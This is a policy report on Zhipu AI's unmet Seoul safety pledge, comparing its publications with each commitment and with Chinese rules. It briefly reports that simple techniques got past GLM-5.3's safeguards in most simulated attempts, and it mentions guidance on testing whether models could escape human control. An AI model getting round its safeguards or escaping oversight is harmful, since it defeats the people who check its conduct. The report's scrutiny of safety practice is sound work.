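# Zhipu AI's Seoul safety pledge and its safety index grades

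## Who is Zhipu AI, and what did it promise in Seoul?

Zhipu AI is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Every company that signed promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it would deal with the most severe risks from its models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based nonprofit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2026 it recorded that Zhipu had signed the commitments but had not published a framework.

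### The company

A team led by Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in June 2019, according to *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 财经网. Figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan rank Zhipu first by 2024 revenue among China's independent developers of general-purpose language models, and second among all such developers in the country. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan, but its net loss was 4.72 billion yuan. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) lists Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi among Zhipu's backers.

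The company's main product is GLM (General Language Model), a family of general-purpose models. Zhipu usually releases them with open weights, meaning that anyone with enough hardware can download the numbers the model learned in training, run it and modify it. This matters for a safety pledge because Zhipu can't recall a model that people have already downloaded or force a new safeguard onto their copies. Most of what it can do about a dangerous model has to happen before release.

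The models are now close enough to the best for that to be a practical concern. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Code Arena's list for front-end web development (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) called it the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. By early November, GLM models accounted for more than 60% of open-weight model use on Databricks, a large US data platform, according to a news item that ran alongside 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*.

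Zhipu released its latest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026. The API, which lets other firms build the model into their own software, was to open after a safety assessment, and the weights were to follow in a "responsible" open release, according to 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*. That report has no details of the assessment, such as who carries it out or what result would hold the model back. GLM-5.5, which may come out in December, is expected to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base model, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*.

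The company goes by several names. It has traded abroad as Z.ai since July 2025. Its registered English name changed from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, while its Chinese name stayed the same (IT之家, *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd*, 2026). It appears on the Seoul list as Zhipu.ai.

In January 2025, between the Seoul signing and the French summit, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to companies that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The notice in the Federal Register (2025), effective 16 January, covers Zhipu and nine other companies, most of them with Zhipu in their names. The department said that they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Exporters need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials refuse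 licences by default. The notice contains nothing about the Seoul commitments or the safety of Zhipu's models.

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising HK$4.3 billion at HK$116.20 a share. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* described it as the first company of its kind in the world to go public. Feng reported a market value above HK$1 trillion in June, but by the morning of 20 November the shares stood at HK$323.60, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). At that price, Zhipu was worth roughly HK$158 billion, based on the 487.6 million shares in its latest monthly return to the exchange, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). Shareholders approved a second listing, in Shanghai, on 22 June, but the return, dated 4 December, still shows only Hong Kong and unlisted shares.

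### Who signed in Seoul

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. On the opening day, the hosts announced the company pledges in a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which listed 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.

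Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. On 7 February 2025, British officials added four more companies to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex reported the same day that they were NVIDIA, the Californian developer Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. That brought the total to 20 signatories three days before the deadline, the opening of the French summit in Paris.

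Governments agreed to separate documents in Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but China did not. China also did not join the 27 nations and the EU that agreed to a ministerial statement the next day, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In that statement, ministers aimed to develop shared risk thresholds. Zhipu therefore made its pledge without a matching one from Beijing.

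Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said in the British press release that "with this advanced technology comes the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", and that developers had to give priority to robust measures for aligning AI systems with human values. He was speaking about artificial general intelligence, and did not mention a framework, a threshold or the French summit. Some other signatories were more specific. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said his company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to a framework that OpenAI had adopted the year before. Most of the quotations in the release are as general as Zhang's, so it would be unfair to read much into his lack of detail. Zhipu's commitments are set out in the text it signed.

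### What the text commits a company to

The signatories promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks". In practice, this is a published document in which a company sets out which severe risks it watches for, when they become intolerable, and what it does then. The level of capability or risk at which that happens is called a threshold. For example, a hypothetical company might set one at the point where a model could guide a person with no laboratory training through making a known biological weapon. Ordinary safeguards are enough until a model reaches the threshold. The company must then add stronger ones that bring the risk back down, or stop.

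AGORA's archived copy of the full pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The first outcome, covered in paragraphs I to V, is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

Under paragraph I, companies agree to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle. They must do this before deployment, but before or during training only "as appropriate". They should consider what the model can do, where and how people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, results from outside evaluators.

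Under Paragraph II, each company promises to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took adequate measures against it. It also promises to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is getting. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

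Paragraph III covers mitigations, the measures that keep risk under the thresholds. Its examples are changes to how the system behaves and strong security for unreleased model weights. Security can prevent the theft of a GLM model before release, but it doesn't help once Zhipu has put the weights online, and people who download them can train safeguards away. A serious answer to paragraph III would therefore have to address Zhipu's decision to release weights at all.

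The hardest promise is in paragraph IV. Companies agree to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below it. Because this covers development, the promise could require a company to abandon a training run as well as hold back a finished product. In paragraph V, companies also agree to keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments and to follow emerging best practice and international standards.

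The second outcome is accountability. In its only paragraph, VI, a company commits to develop and keep reviewing its internal governance, assign roles and responsibilities for the earlier promises, and give the people in those roles enough resources.

The third outcome is transparency. Paragraph VII commits companies to tell the public how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home government, as appropriate. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves no outsiders could therefore comply by saying so.

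### What had a deadline and what did not

Only one item in the pledge has a deadline. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by "the upcoming AI Summit in France" to show how they had met the commitments. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, almost nine months after Zhipu signed. According to the press release, companies would take input on their thresholds from trusted actors before publishing, so the hosts evidently expected the work to start well before the summit.

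The other commitments have no end date, including the risk assessments, the internal governance and the promise to halt. Nor does a separate list of practices that the signatories affirmed alongside the numbered paragraphs. The list includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts by staff and outsiders to make a model do harm), protection against insider threats, incentives for outsiders to report flaws, ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what a model can and cannot do.

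A signatory that hasn't published a framework has broken the dated promise, and this is easy to check. The missing framework is much weaker evidence about whether the signatory meets its continuing duties, because a company can test its models thoroughly and publish nothing. Likewise, a published framework doesn't prove that the company follows it. But good private practice isn't enough, because paragraph VII makes public reporting a separate continuing duty.

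The exception for sensitive information would justify Zhipu leaving details out of a framework. It is hard to see how it could justify having no framework, because the promise to publish one is in the opening paragraph, outside paragraph VII, and has no exception attached. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change and their reasons in public updates. The commitments make no provision for a company that is late, and nothing in them suggests that the duty to publish lapsed when the summit ended.

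A company in Zhipu's position could make a better argument from the definition of frontier AI. The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, that covers the models of only a handful of leading developers, so a company some way behind them could say that it has no such model and therefore nothing to put in a framework. This would be an odd defence for a company that chose to sign, and GLM-5.2's rankings in June 2026 make it less plausible.

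### What the companies decide for themselves, and who can hold them to it

The text leaves the most important choices to each company. It doesn't list the severe risks. The ministers in Seoul gave examples in their own statement, which the companies did not sign, such as AI that helps malicious actors who want chemical or biological weapons and AI that can evade human oversight. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed one and whether its mitigations are good enough. The closest the text comes to requiring an outside check is saying that companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and in keeping with international agreements those governments have joined. Zhipu's home government, China, did not join the Seoul statement on shared thresholds. Zhipu also signed a set of Chinese industry commitments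 in December 2024, but the Seoul text has no clause allowing a pledge made elsewhere to replace the published framework.

The commitments are voluntary by their own wording, and no one can enforce them. No regulator or secretariat is responsible for checking compliance, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty or procedure for removal from the list. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the British press release but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

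There was already reason to doubt voluntary pledges. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary pledges were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

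## Has Zhipu published the safety framework it promised?

Zhipu had not published its safety framework by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the index, published in July, FLI lists Zhipu as "Signed" under the Seoul commitments but reports that its safety framework "is not published". FLI's first recommendation to the company is to publish a full framework and a governance structure.

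Zhipu does not seem to have acted on that advice. The index examined GLM-5, and the company has since released GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4. It has also published model weights, benchmark scores, a list of software flaws its models found and several statements about security, but no safety framework had appeared among them by early December.

In August 2026, after FLI's cut-off date, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety checks and described some of the safeguards it was adding. This is probably the closest the company has publicly come to the kind of risk management that the Seoul text describes.

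### What Zhipu has published instead

Most of what Zhipu publishes about its models concerns their performance. The main paper on the current family, *GLM-5* by Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues (2026), is about AI agents that do software engineering. Its acknowledgements list about fifty launch partners, mostly companies that host the model or build coding tools on it. None is listed as a safety tester, though a list of launch partners wouldn't necessarily include safety testers.

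The Future of Life Institute also looked for a detailed behaviour specification for GLM-5 and found none. A behaviour specification is a public document that sets out how a company wants its model to behave and what the model should refuse to do. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one.

Zhipu's model card for its August release, *GLM-5.3*, has no section on safety. A model card is the page of basic facts that a developer publishes alongside a model, and this one showed 410,074 downloads of the model in a single month. It has no thresholds, no tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and no figures on how often the model refuses dangerous requests. It does cover capabilities in detail, comparing GLM-5.3 with seven other models on 16 benchmarks, three of which measure hacking skill. Its footnotes include the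 time limits and sampling settings of individual tests. Zhipu also admits in the card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would report capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", but the card leaves out inappropriate uses.

Publishing so little about safety is normal among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of them, including Zhipu, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those models had a result at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. These totals combine the nine companies, so they can't show whether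 Zhipu is better or worse than the rest, and any of the companies may have run tests it didn't publish.

Zhipu's leaders have spoken more openly than the company has in its documents, but on different questions. In October 2025, chief executive Zhang Peng signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute found no other corporate leader from the nine companies among the signatories. But the statement concerns a future technology that everyone would have to give up together, and it places no limit on any GLM model.

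Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has argued for releasing frontier AI openly. In July 2026 he said that AI security comes from openness, not barriers, as Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. His position is about who should have access to powerful models, but it leaves open what Zhipu would do with a model too dangerous for everyone to have, which a safety framework is meant to settle.

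Zhipu's other publications have less to do with severe risks. In September 2026, after a dispute over how its ZCode programming tool handled users' data, Zhipu apologised and published the tool's source code. It also planned another privacy measure, an option for business customers to have none of their data retained, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026). Zhipu has also signed the Chinese industry commitments, which are a pledge and not a framework. They are more relevant than the privacy measures because they encourage companies to set up safety teams and test models rigorously, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

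### The delay to GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the weights would follow in about two weeks, once it had completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters that day, described several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before.

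The model's hacking skill prompted the caution. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn flaws in real software into working attacks. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below the 78.0% of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. But the company had not planned the jump in the model's ability to exploit them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

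ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) says that researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab joined Zhipu in "intensive red-teaming trials", which uncovered 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The partners used GLM-5.3 to attack other people's software so that the flaws could be fixed. This work is useful and is good evidence of what the model can do, but red-teaming in the Seoul sense means attacking the model itself to find out whether a criminal could get it to help. DeepLearning.AI's article mentions a safety evaluation with vetted security partners before Zhipu released the weights, which sounds closer to this, but it gives no details of the tests.

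Zhipu released the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. It also released a licence and notes on the benchmark methods. The model card has no results from the safety evaluation, so readers can't tell what the evaluators tested, what they found or whether Zhipu changed anything in response. Zhipu had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same series. DeepLearning.AI's account of that earlier release mentions no safety evaluation.

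Zhipu can screen requests and monitor the model's work on its own servers, but once the weights are public, people who run a downloaded copy can leave out these new safeguards. Axios reported that Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement on X that it wouldn't be able to control how people modify or use the model. The safeguards may be weak even if no one retrains the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

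### Zhipu's publications against the text of the pledge

A company could keep many of the Seoul commitments without writing a document called a safety framework, so the table compares Zhipu's publications with each of the commitments' eight paragraphs. The verdicts are deliberately generous. "Partly met" means that Zhipu has published something relevant to the paragraph, even if it concerns a single model. "Not met" means that the paragraph requires a company to set something out and Zhipu has not done so. "No evidence" is for internal arrangements, which may exist without outsiders knowing.

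| Paragraph | What it asks for | What Zhipu has made public | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Scores on three hacking benchmarks; a safety evaluation before the release of the GLM-5.3 weights, without results | Partly met |
| II | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | None | Not met |
| III | An account of how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds | A general description of the safeguards on GLM-5.3 | Partly met |
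| IV | A process, fixed in advance, for a model that reaches a threshold, including a promise to stop | One delay, announced with the model; no general process and no promise to stop | Not met |
| V | Continued investment in the ability to do all this | Some safety research and incident-response systems, which the Future of Life Institute credits | Partly met |
| VI | Internal governance, with assigned roles and resources | No clear governance structure | No evidence |
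| VII | Public reporting on paragraphs I to VI | Announcements about GLM-5.3; nothing on II, IV or VI | Partly met |
| VIII | An explanation of how outsiders take part, if at all | The involvement of security partners in GLM-5.3; nothing on outside checks of a framework | Partly met |

Zhipu has met none of the eight commitments in full. Most of the credit in the table is for how it handled one model in August 2026, more than two years after it signed the pledge.

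Some of the verdicts could easily be harsher. Paragraph III calls for an explanation of how mitigations will keep risks within defined thresholds, which a company without thresholds can't really give. A strict reader would mark it "not met", and might do the same for paragraph VII, because a few announcements about one model fall far short of explaining how Zhipu carries out six commitments.

Paragraph I calls for an assessment before a company deploys a model, and offering a model to paying customers is deployment, whether or not the weights are public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 as available to coding subscribers and through Zhipu's API while Zhipu was still holding back the weights until the evaluation finished. Subscribers also got GLM-5.4 before its announced safety assessment. Zhipu may well have run earlier checks on both models, but the assessments it announced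 came after the first stage of release, though before the later stages.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, using its own evaluations and results reported by Zhipu. Under paragraph VIII, Zhipu is supposed to explain how it involves outsiders in its own decisions. CAISI's assessment doesn't count as such an explanation, because anyone can test a model whose weights are online without being invited by its developer.

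### Why the delay doesn't count as a threshold

With GLM-5.3, Zhipu measured a dangerous capability, found more of it than it expected and held back the weights. This looks at first like acting on a threshold, so the verdict on paragraph II needs a fuller defence.

If Zhipu did have a threshold in mind, outsiders can't work out from its publications where it was. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and, if Wagner is right that the August delay was new, was released without a delay. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. The threshold could lie anywhere between those two figures. It could also be on a different test, such as ExploitGym, where the number of attack-development tasks that the model completed within six hours rose from 39 to 130. Or there may have been no number, and someone at Zhipu simply judged the model to be worrying. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess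 whether a model has crossed a threshold, but at least for anyone outside the company, it isn't possible here.

Paragraph II is also about risks that would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Zhipu gave a rough release date the day it announced the delay, but it did not name any result that would have made it withhold the weights for longer or permanently. It then published them early. The plan was a release schedule that included a safety check, whereas a threshold would have made the release depend on the result of that check.

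Zhipu also hasn't published the explanation and examples that should accompany the thresholds, or mentioned any input from trusted actors. The closest it has come to examples is its description of requests the safeguards should allow, such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised security testing. None of these describes a situation in which the model itself would be too dangerous to release.

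The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Zhipu ran three hacking benchmarks before releasing the weights, which is a reasonable start. But it admitted that the capability grew faster than expected, which suggests that its forecasts during training were poor or that it had none. Hacking is also the only severe risk with any public sign of monitoring. The model card has nothing comparable on biological or chemical weapons, or on a model acting outside human control.

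Zhipu might have detailed thresholds in an internal document, but it promised to publish them. Doing so wouldn't take much work. Zhipu already runs ExploitBench, so it could, for example, pledge not to release the weights of any model that scores above 60% on that benchmark after testers have trained away its refusals. People could argue about whether 60% is the right number, but they could check whether Zhipu had kept its word.

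### How many other signatories have published one

Zhipu is one of eight companies, out of the twenty that have signed the Seoul commitments, without a published safety policy by METR's count. METR, a US-based nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The count is a running total, so it doesn't show how many of the twelve had published by the February 2025 deadline. It also depends on what METR accepts as a frontier safety policy, and a signatory might believe it has met the promise with a document that METR leaves out.

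The Future of Life Institute covers fewer companies but gives a date for its evidence. Seven of the nine developers in its July 2026 index had signed in Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Zhipu and the French company Mistral had not. The other two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have no framework either, but they never signed the pledge to publish one.

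Mistral's place on that list suggests that the missing framework is not a peculiarly Chinese problem. METR's list includes Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Cohere from Canada, which all signed on the same day as Zhipu, as well as Magic, which signed later. Their inclusion suggests that companies other than the biggest American labs can write a framework.

Publishing a framework is only a minimal step. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published one, but according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), they have since weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Such pledges are close to the central commitment in paragraph IV. FLI also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which made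 its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Zhipu's missing document matters even though companies can easily weaken the ones they publish. FLI knew that the four companies had retreated because their pledges were in writing, so reviewers could compare the old versions with the new ones and object. Nobody could do this if Zhipu quietly decided to accept more risk than it accepted in August, because there would be no earlier text to compare.

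### What Zhipu has said about the missing framework

Zhipu doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it has no framework or said when it might publish one. It has been asked directly about its framework at least once. In the survey for the July 2025 edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies that had signed in Seoul to choose the level that best described their framework's status, and the first option was "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". That question covered only the framework's status, not the reasons for it.

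None of Zhipu's other statements explains why it missed the deadline. Tang's case for openness explains why the company releases weights, but not why it lacks a written policy. If anything, a company that believes in openness has less reason to keep its thresholds private. Reviewers for the 2026 index complained that Zhipu defers entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks, but that is their description of its strategy, not an explanation the company has given for the delay.

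Zhipu has also not publicly claimed that its models fall outside the commitments' definition of frontier AI. In the summer of 2026, it could have cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to support such a claim. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it ran the tests, but trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap was closing, since the same tests had put earlier open-weight models six to ten months behind. The claim would also be hard to reconcile with Zhipu's advertising two months after GLM-5.2 came out, which said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark.

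## Do Chinese rules and pledges take the framework's place?

Chinese officials have far more power over Zhipu than anyone has under the Seoul commitments. But the binding rules mostly concern what AI services show the public, and none explicitly covers the severe risks a safety framework is meant to address. The Chinese industry commitments, which Zhipu signed in December 2024, come closer, but they contain no promise to stop and no duty to publish a framework.

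### The case for judging Zhipu by Chinese norms

A published safety policy matters most where there is no law. In July 2025 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed regulation on frontier AI, so outsiders could hold an American developer to little except its own promises. A Chinese developer must satisfy a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, and that regulator can shut the service down. On this view, Zhipu's website is the wrong place to look for a policy document, because the company shows its safety work to officials.

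The Future of Life Institute accepted part of this argument in its July 2025 index. It gave Zhipu a failing overall grade, but noted that it was scoring companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms that are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that China relies less on self-governance because it already regulates advanced AI. In the 2026 edition, the institute again suggested that different regulatory expectations may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments.

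The Chinese state has also claimed the role of overseeing AI safety. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and classed AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Consistent with this, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a written policy of notifying a regulator, though not the public, if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI and xAI said they had no written requirement to notify anyone.

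This is a reasonable defence if the regulators are checking for the same dangers that a framework would cover.

### What the law requires

The main rules for Zhipu's products are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Together with related rules on algorithms and synthetic media, they require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities, carry out a security assessment before launch, keep records of where training data came from, and make their models refuse certain requests. The Cyberspace Administration of China is one of several agencies that enforce the rules.

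The Future of Life Institute lists the penalties as fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores, loss of licences and prison. For Zhipu, 5% of 2025 revenue would be about 36 million yuan, though suspension would probably do the company more harm.

Filing is a routine step for Chinese AI services. By the end of August 2025, 538 generative AI services had completed it and another 263 applications or features had registered, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a Chinese industry report. Only a few of those services could have run on models near the frontier. The published rules don't require special checks for the most capable models, though a procedure for hundreds of ordinary products could still include them.

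Since 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. This requirement is stricter than the Seoul signatories' general promise to help users recognise such content. Labels help against deception and fraud, but they don't prevent a model from helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

### What the safety assessment tests

The security assessment looks most like a substitute for a framework, since it comes before launch and a company can fail it. Its content comes largely from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when judging whether a company has met its legal duties, so in practice companies have to follow it.

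The standard's text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. The next three groups are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two risks are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The list does not include weapons development or loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier version and noted a similar mix of risks, some widely recognised abroad, such as algorithmic bias, and others specific to China's censored internet.

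A company must test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of those risks before any filtering. The company also needs separate banks of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It has to screen its training data and can't use any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

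Some dangerous requests would fall under these rules. A request for bomb-making instructions could count as promoting terrorism, and the list also covers any other content the law prohibits. But a pass rate is a poor safeguard against severe risks. A model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable if those answers are rude or inaccurate, but not if they include working instructions for a nerve agent.

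The rule on refusals could even work against a biological safeguard. Models must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". If someone asks for help with a failed virus culture and the question looks like ordinary laboratory work, a company worried about biological weapons might want its model to refuse, or to answer only verified researchers. Read literally, the standard requires the model to answer. The drafters were probably trying to stop models from refusing harmless questions about subjects the test bank must cover, such as Chinese history, religion and gender. Regulators may well not enforce this requirement against a biology filter.

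The standard also applies to services offered to the public through a chat window, an API or similar means. It has no specific requirements for publishing model weights. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, also cover development, before there is any service to assess.

The standard requires Chinese companies to disclose some information to the public, not only to officials. Providers have to tell users about the limitations of their service, give summary information about its models and algorithms, and say which people and uses it is suitable for. These disclosures amount to much less than a framework.

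### Guidance on weapons and loss of control

Chinese policymakers discuss severe risks, mainly in documents they can't enforce. The most important is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, the national committee that also drafts cybersecurity standards. Version 1.0 (2024) set out general principles. Version 2.0 deals directly with extreme risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, it warns about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and calls on developers to test regularly whether their models could escape human control. It also recommends regular safety evaluations with a system for classifying and grading risks.

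This covers many of the same topics as a company safety framework, but none of the articles that FLI cites calls for a company to publish its own thresholds or commit to stopping when it reaches one. A company that ignores the guidance faces no legal penalty, though it can lose subsidies, government contracts and goodwill.

Local rules don't take the framework's place. Shenzhen's regulation requires high-risk AI applications to be assessed in advance but doesn't specify which risks to assess, and it doesn't apply to GLM because Zhipu is based in Beijing. A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but a later article of the standard limits the required evaluation to cyberattacks.

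National policy is still changing. In September 2026 Concordia AI covered version 3.0 of the TC260 framework and reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Both developments came after the July index, so FLI's summary of Chinese policy is already somewhat out of date. If binding rules follow, the argument that regulation replaces a published framework will be stronger.

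### The Chinese industry commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the work on the commitments that Zhipu signed in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that this official backing gives the commitments particular weight. An earlier pledge from the alliance helped lay the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so these commitments could also become regulation.

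The first seventeen companies to sign included Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Ant, SenseTime and the state-owned operator China Mobile. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the two sets of promises closely mirror each other, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

The six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) cover safety teams and risk management, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and research. The table compares their wording with the Seoul text and gives the relevant paragraph or commitment in brackets.

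| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, give reasons and examples, and check whether a model has crossed the line (II) | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold (IV) | No promise to stop; outline processes for identifying and mitigating risks (I) |
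| Publication | Publish a framework by the French summit (opening paragraph) and report on how the company carries it out (VII) | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks, with no required framework and no deadline (V) |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) | Red-team models before release or update, with priority for general abilities and uses such as healthcare and finance (II) |
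| Responsibility | Assign roles and provide resources (VI) | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams (I) |
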